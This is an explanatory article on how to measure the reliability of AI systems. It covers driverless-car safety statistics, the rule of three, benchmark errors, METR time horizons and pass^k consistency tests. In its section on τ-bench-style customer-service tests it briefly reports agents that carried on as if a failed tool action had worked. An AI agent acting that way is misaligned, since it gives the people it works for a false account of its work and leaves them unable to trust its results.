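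Passing a set of simulated tests can also create false confidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) relate this to the "pesticide paradox" in software testing: once developers have fixed every bug their tests can detect, the remaining bugs are the ones the tests miss.

To widen the range of its tests, Waymo announced a system in February 2026 that generates new scenes, called the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce matching camera and lidar (laser distance) data, so Waymo's driving software can respond as if the scene were real. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change what other road users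 do, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

This is a more direct response to the long tail than driving more miles, because it draws on experience from far outside the fleet. Waymo did not report how much it reduces failures on real roads, and the months after the announcement were not encouraging. One of the published scenes shows a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. In May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid standing water, and in June it issued another recall over construction zones, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

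Nobody outside Waymo knows how many other failures the simulations prevented, so the recalls are weak evidence against simulation, but they do show that simulating one flooded street does not prepare a car for every flooded street. Koopman expects generated scenes to help with some unusual combinations, but he thinks they probably will not be enough.

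## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

After a developer has fixed every known failure, someone still has to show that the unknown ones are rare enough for unsupervised use. The simplest evidence is a long run of trials without a failure, and a short calculation gives the required length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean run would be remarkable luck. By convention, testers reject any value of p that makes the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which

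(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

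The table applies the rule to the four jobs whose reliability thresholds came from rough guesses about costs.

| Job | Reliability threshold | Uses without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Deciding on a refund | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Reading a medical scan | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Driving a taxi for a mile | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

One person could check the emails in an afternoon. A hospital that reads 100 scans a day would take about four years to read enough scans, and each would need a correct diagnosis to compare with the system's.

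For an AI agent that has to succeed 99.9% of the time, the rule requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. If a person takes ten minutes to check each result, that is 500 hours of work. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test grows to about 4,700 runs. To have a good chance of passing, the agent has to be much better than the target. An agent that fails an average of once in 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails an average of once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

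The 3,000 runs also have to be a fair sample of what users will ask for. Running 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but very little information about a 31st task. A fair sample is hard to get when a system faces many different rare situations, because the tester has to include situations that nobody has listed.

### Miles needed to compare cars with human drivers

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would not be enough even with no deaths.

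In practice, some deaths will occur, and then the fleet needs many more miles. Random counts typically vary by about their square root. If a fleet has 96 deaths, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √96, or about 19 deaths, which is 20%. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths.

Showing that a driverless car is safer than human drivers takes even more testing. Suppose the car is truly 20% safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43, but bad luck alone could easily add 11 deaths to the car's total and erase the difference. A test of that length would therefore detect the improvement only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting it 80% of the time would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the 100 cars.

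These totals depend heavily on how much safer the car is. For a 5% improvement, the total rises to 215 billion miles. If a car caused 80% fewer deaths, about 600 million miles would probably be enough to show that it was safer than human drivers, because it would pass with two deaths over a distance in which they would cause six or seven.

Developers can get evidence sooner by counting less severe crashes, which are much more common. Kalra and Paddock's own results support this approach.

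| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to match the human rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet with 200 million miles has driven far enough to meet every figure in the injury and crash columns. A low injury rate is also encouraging evidence about deaths, but it can't replace a count of them. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, and a driverless car may have a different ratio because it makes different mistakes. A car that never bumps into anything at low speed but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian on a fast, dark road could halve injuries without reducing deaths. Eliminating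 speeding and drunk driving, on the other hand, could reduce deaths more than injuries.

The human benchmark for minor crashes is also poor, because people often don't report them. Kalra and Paddock say the true rate may be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. A robotaxi company that reported every crash and had 250 per 100 million miles would look about 30% worse than human drivers if compared with the reported human rate, but 35% better if compared with the higher estimate.

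### What weakens a good record

In December 2025, a member of a safety engineers' mailing list asked for comments on the RAND calculation. Koopman (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* with five reasons why such a record might not show that the cars are acceptably safe.

Each software update could invalidate the experience that came before it. The 100-car fleet would cover 420,000 miles a week, so if its software changed weekly, each version would drive less than 0.2% of the 275 million miles needed. Starting again after every update would make the test impossible, but counting all the old miles means assuming that no update made the car worse. Most updates presumably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so the old miles still provide some evidence, but the rule of three gives no way to decide how much weight to give them.

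Changes in the cars' surroundings raise the same difficulty. Ten million miles without a failure in a desert city are weak evidence that the cars will rarely fail in snow.

Two of Koopman's objections concern the human benchmark. Human crash rates depend on many factors and are hard to determine, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. They might count only crashes that were mostly the car's fault, or only those that led to an insurance payment. They might also compare their cars' driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. Death rates vary so much by type of road that such a comparison could easily produce a false 20% improvement.

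The benchmark also gets harder to meet as driving gets safer. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, according to Kalra and Paddock. By the rule of three, showing that a car matched the 1994 rate would have taken about 173 million miles without a death, compared with 294 million for the rate of 1.02 from the first half of 2026.

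Koopman's last objection, which he and Widen had already made, is that a good average rate is not enough, and driving more miles would not resolve it. His other objections become less serious when the measured difference is large. If a fleet has 80% fewer injuries than the human benchmark, the benchmark would have to be five times too high to erase the advantage, whereas a modest error could erase a 20% improvement.

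People can also be too cautious with the rule, because 3/n is an upper limit and the true failure rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record of zero failures with whatever else is known, because a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions later. A company that treated 3/n as the expected failure rate might keep paying a checker for years longer than necessary.

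Kalra told Congress in 2017 that there was no proven, practical way to show that a driverless car was safe before widespread use. In her testimony, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, she suggested exempting a small number of unconventional vehicles from federal design standards, and raising that number once they had proved safe on the road. The limit at the time was 2,500 sales a year per exemption, and developers wanted up to 100,000.

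If each car drives 50,000 miles a year and the design turns out to be twice as deadly as human drivers, a fleet of 2,500 would kill two or three people in a year, while a fleet of 100,000 would kill more than 100. The smaller fleet would still drive 125 million miles a year, enough to reveal a high injury rate within months. But it would expose its passengers and the people around it to the risk that testing beforehand is supposed to avoid.

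### Why benchmarks cannot measure the later nines

The usual benchmarks for language models provide little evidence about failures rarer than one in 100, even though these models should be easier to test than self-driving cars, which need roads. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 questions shows only that the failure rate on similar questions is probably below 1%. To show five nines (99.999%) of reliability, a model would have to answer 300,000 questions without a mistake.

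The answer key would have to be almost perfect too. If 5% of its answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the mistakes. Researchers often retire a benchmark when scores reach 90% to 95%, assuming that the remaining errors come from the benchmark itself.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked that assumption on samples from 15 popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The method misses a bad question if every model's answer matches the key, so some errors probably remain.

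Researchers removed 27 of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and corrected the answers to three more. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so faults in the benchmark had caused more than three-quarters of the apparent failures. Faulty questions explained far fewer of the failures on a test of what pronouns refer to, where cleaning reduced the average only from 16.6 errors to 15.0. One question in that test described someone who stirred coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" meant the pen instead of the coffee.

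The cleaned questions also revealed a pattern in the failures. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus to get exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. The model could still get an excellent score on a benchmark with only a few such problems, and the pattern would go unnoticed.

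These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better. But harder tests also have wrong answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. For 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers chose questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole exam may differ.

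Most benchmarks also give a model one attempt per question. With enough questions, this gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it doesn't show whether a model that scores 98% always fails on the same 2% of questions or fails on any question one time in 50. A company can assign a known set of difficult tasks to people, but if any task might fail, it has to check them all.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency with 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it gets all four right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Researchers use similar repeated-run measures for AI agents.

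The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100% on a lenient measure that required only one success in several attempts. When they had to be right consistently, their average fell to about 86%, and the best model scored 92%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting four independent questions right. But the perfect scores on the lenient measure suggest that the models mostly had the necessary ability and did not use it consistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

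The results exaggerate how often these models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, which excluded the many easy questions that all five had answered correctly every time. The exam is also too small to measure very low failure rates. Even if a model passed all 136 families, we could conclude only that it probably fails on fewer than about 2% of families like them.

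## How errors add up over long tasks

A language model can go wrong only once on an exam question. An AI agent that moves a company's records to a new database works through hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and every one has to succeed, then the chance of completing n steps is

p^n.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

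| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in a task's length requires one more nine of reliability per step to keep the same success rate. An agent with two nines per step (99%) finishes a ten-step demonstration 90% of the time, but it needs four nines (99.99%) to do equally well over 1,000 steps.

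### LeCun's argument against language models

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models were a dead end. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun assumed that each token has some probability e of making the answer wrong, and that later tokens can't correct the error. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

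If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fatal error, a model would get 37% of its 1,000-token answers right and almost none of its 10,000-token answers. Yet models now often solve hard problems while writing far more than 10,000 tokens. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, the same calculation implies about 7 fatal errors per million tokens. Agents clearly make more mistakes than that, so most of their mistakes must not be fatal.

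LeCun's algebra is correct, but his assumptions are doubtful, starting with the one that errors are independent. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, averaged over many 100-step tasks. If the errors are independent, it finishes 37% of the tasks without a mistake. If they all fall in the same 1% of tasks, where it misunderstood the request and got every step wrong, it finishes 99%.

Agents can also fix many of their errors. When a program crashes, the agent can read the error message and rewrite the code. If it fixes nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step has the same effect as a rate of 0.1%, and the agent finishes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

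Some steps also matter far more than others. If only five of the 100 steps can ruin the task, an agent that gets each of them right 99% of the time will finish 95% of its tasks. (The decisive steps may well be the hard ones, though. At 90% each, the agent finishes only 59%.)

Long answers are therefore not bound to fail, but a weaker version of LeCun's argument still holds. Serious errors that go unnoticed add up, and longer tasks offer more chances to make one. An agent can fix a crash far more easily than a wrong assumption that it made in the first hour and never checks again.

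### Small gains per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Setting p^n to 50% and solving for n gives the number of steps that an agent can complete half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69/(1 − p).

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 34 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long, though on a benchmark of single steps it would look like progress was ending.

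One experiment tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make it themselves. The researchers gave each model a list of words with a number for each word. On every turn they told the model which words to look up, and it had to add those numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

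The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made a new one. This happened with larger models too, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

This effect would not change the result of the p^n formula, which treats a task as failed after the first error. It does weaken the argument that agents can recover, because a model that makes more errors after seeing its own is least reliable when it has an error to fix. However, keeping a running total is an artificial task, and these models did not get the error messages that a coding agent gets.

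### A half-life for AI agents

p^n is hard to apply to real work because nobody can say how many steps a software project has. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) instead measured tasks by how long they would take a person. He proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute of that time.

His data came from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, has AIs attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating each AI's success rate to the time the professionals took. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents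 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

If the risk per minute is constant, success declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays. An agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h),

so h is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

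h × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%, and so on) divides the horizon by ten.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newest tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Under Ord's model, an AI with a 27-hour half-life has a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. That horizon would have to grow 69-fold to reach 27 hours, which takes 6.1 doublings, or about 22 months at the reported rate. If an AI completes a 27-hour task half the time in November 2026, its successors would complete it 99% of the time in about September 2028. Reaching 99.9% would take another 3.3 doublings, or 12 months.

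METR has not measured any of these last figures. They follow from the model and the assumption that horizons keep doubling at the same pace.

When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so each additional nine of reliability would have taken about two years. Karpathy gave the same pace for Tesla's cars, which is probably a coincidence. But Ord's model also implies that nines arrive at regular intervals, as Karpathy claimed, for as long as the doubling continues.

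### Measured 80% horizons

METR also estimates the length of task that each AI completes 80% of the time, which provides a check on Ord's model. Ord considered the match close enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, given the noise in the data. Ord's model fits the later AIs less well. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which quotes METR's results. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a METR researcher who was only fairly sure that it belonged to that AI.

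| AI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 1.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.9 hours | A little over 1 hour |

From the first of these models to the last, the 50% horizon grew 12-fold but the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, so the 80% horizon shrank from a quarter of the 50% horizon to less than a tenth of it. If that trend continued, agents would take longer than the half-life model predicts to become reliable at tasks they can already do half the time.

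METR nevertheless describes the two trends as very similar, and part of the widening gap may come from its method. AIs occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve METR fits to the results, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model was credited with more successes, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This made the 80% horizon about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

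Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time on a 15-minute task of average difficulty may succeed much less often on 15-minute tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower its success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was under a minute.

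METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variety, since they fit it to all the tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and found 80% horizons twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. He suspected that Moss's were so short because the human times for many tasks are only guesses, and Moss's model treated errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty. If experts differ this much about the 80% horizon, which METR has measured, they can hardly know the 99% horizon precisely.

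### Evidence that the risk falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one parameter, k, to the half-life formula, so that an agent completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, the risk per minute is constant. If k is above 1, the risk rises as the task goes on, as it would if each error led to more errors. If k is below 1, the risk falls. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AIs, and about 0.37 for the human professionals.

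This persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that k is below 1, which means the risk of failure falls during a task, and took 0.6 as typical. For the same 50% horizon, a falling risk gives a higher success rate than a constant risk on tasks longer than the horizon. It gives a lower success rate on shorter tasks, because more of the risk comes at the start.

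The next table applies both versions to an AI with a 27-hour horizon. The lag is the time until the horizon at each success rate reaches 27 hours, if horizons double every 3.6 months and k stays the same.

| Success rate | Horizon, constant risk | Lag | Horizon, k = 0.6 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 months | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 months | 70 minutes | 16 months |
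| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months | 84 seconds | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 months | 2 seconds | 57 months |

With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, which is closer to most of METR's measurements than a third is. But the wait for 99% reliability grows from under two years to three, and each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes 20 months instead of 12. With k = 0.9, the 99% horizon would be about 15 minutes.

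We can't tell from the data which curve to use. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's own and found that each fitted seven of the 14 AIs better. The two curves give similar results in the middle, where most of the data are, but very different ones at the extremes. In Ord's example, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

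A value of k below 1 also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. The risk of failure per hour is constant within each group, but nearly all of the ten-hour tasks that the agent completes belong to the easier group. When the results are pooled, the risk therefore appears to fall with task length.

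Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that such mixing is common. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon and always failed on another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts either succeeded every time or failed every time. That figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the AI and the task's length. Whether an agent fails therefore depends heavily on the task, and not just on bad luck during the attempt.

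Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of a task, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. This finding makes little difference to the 50% horizons of the strongest AIs, which are far longer than 30 minutes. But it could matter a lot for a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, because a tiny change in the agent's reliability could move a horizon in that range by many minutes.

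### How much weight the numbers can bear

METR does not report 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability takes about 300 attempts without a failure, preferably on different tasks of similar length. METR's earlier suite had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. A 99% horizon would also be fragile. Under METR's formula, counting the short tasks in its test with Opus 4.6 as successes would lengthen the 99% horizon more than tenfold, from less than half a minute to about four minutes.

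The 50% horizons are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. One reason is that people have completed few of the longest tasks under timed conditions. When METR (2026) updated its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

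The lags are less sensitive than the horizons to errors of this kind. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Assuming constant risk, an error of that size would put the 99% horizon between 10 and 54 minutes, but would shift the 22-month lag by only about two months. The choice of curve moves the lag by more than a year.

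The horizons also apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. A follow-up study by METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Company data may show a similar gap for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated 80% horizons for models used inside OpenAI and Google by converting their scores on a general capabilities index into METR's units. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

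Naam's conversion is rough, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But even a tenth of the gap he estimates would be about as large as the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons under constant risk. Someone planning to leave an agent unsupervised would then have to allow for both gaps.

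## Why agents with high scores still give uneven results

Two AI agents can both succeed 90% of the time and still be very different to work with. Suppose a steady agent always completes the same nine tasks in ten and fails the tenth, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If a company gives them every task eight times, the steady agent gets all eight attempts right on 90% of the tasks. The erratic agent does so on only about 43% (0.9^8), so the company has to check all of its work.

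An average score is the same for both agents. A 50% time horizon has the same weakness, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out.

### pass^k and τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed measuring the difference with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

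C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. For example, ten attempts form 45 possible pairs. If eight of the ten succeeded, 28 of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 28/45, or 62%.

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems, where tests can pick out the attempt that worked. It fits refund requests less well, because the agent usually gets only one attempt at each.

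τ-bench imitates customer service at a shop and an airline. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent has to follow the shop's written policy and update its database, and a program compares the final database with the only correct result. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 test, succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it was steady on some tasks and erratic on others.

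In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of the same type, with 507 tasks from retail, travel, insurance and internal support desks. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The last column shows pass^20 divided by the average. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, uses this ratio as its measure of robustness.

| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeed | Ratio |
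|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have average success rates only one percentage point apart, but GPT-6 Astra completes more than two and a half times as many tasks every time. On the tasks that each model doesn't complete every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeds in about 21% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in about 48%. For Kimi-K3, these tasks make up most of the test. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration showing only its best attempts would make it look excellent.

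Some of this unevenness comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes between attempts. Real customers vary their wording too, so an agent needs to cope with that. On average across the models, about 80% of failures came from tool errors, failed lookups and similar problems that the agent did not recover from. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the failed action had worked.

A low pass^k doesn't always mean that an agent is erratic. An agent that always fails also scores zero, and a company could at least plan around such consistent failure. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one class of task.

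### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task exactly is only one way to test an agent. Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields think about reliability, then divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
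| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show whether it has succeeded? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

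Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. The second was the airline half of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the requests, changed the data formats or made tools fail 20% of the time.

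For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)^2. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough attempts, the steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some failed when a request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the models got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

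The reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so these results do not mean that agents fail as often as they used to. An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, one agent completes only 17% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another, which most companies would prefer, completes 71% but has an outcome consistency of 0.71.

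Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but argue that current agents are too far from perfect for this to matter. Their tests used only one software setup per benchmark, and another might have given different results.

### Whether newer models are steadier

The first version of the study covered models released up to January 2026. Princeton later added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy jumped again, but reliability rose only a little on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The update also corrected the consistency formula, which had given every task with mixed results a score of zero, but the general trend remained after the correction.

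Results for models released since then are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra's pass^20 in Li and colleagues' test was 80% of its average, whereas GPT-4o's pass^8 in 2024 was only about 40% of its average, even though eight successes in a row are easier to get than 20. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that consistency in structured customer service can improve a lot. Kimi-K3 had a similar average to GPT-6 Astra but a much lower ratio, which shows that a model can match another's average without being as consistent.

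*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both newer models varied less between runs on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks. But on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional tasks, Opus 5.5 got mixed results on 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 11 for Opus 5. These differences are small enough to be chance. Rabanser and colleagues' finding therefore still holds in a weaker form. A new model is usually more accurate than the last, but we can't assume it is also more consistent.

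### How much one recorded pass proves

Sediqin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a pass on a benchmark can be trusted. They ran five agents five times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which grades results as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The share of tasks on which an agent's grade varied between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

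Measurements of this unevenness also varied. Sonnet had mixed grades on 46% of a group of 50 tasks but on only 25% of the 87 tasks, although the 50 came from the same set.

Repeat runs scored lower on average than the recorded run when a recorded pass did not hold up, and higher when a recorded failure did not hold up. Luck would produce this pattern, because an agent that passes a task half the time records a pass only on its good runs. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the overall averages were about right, but someone who wants to hand over one particular task can't rely on that cancellation.

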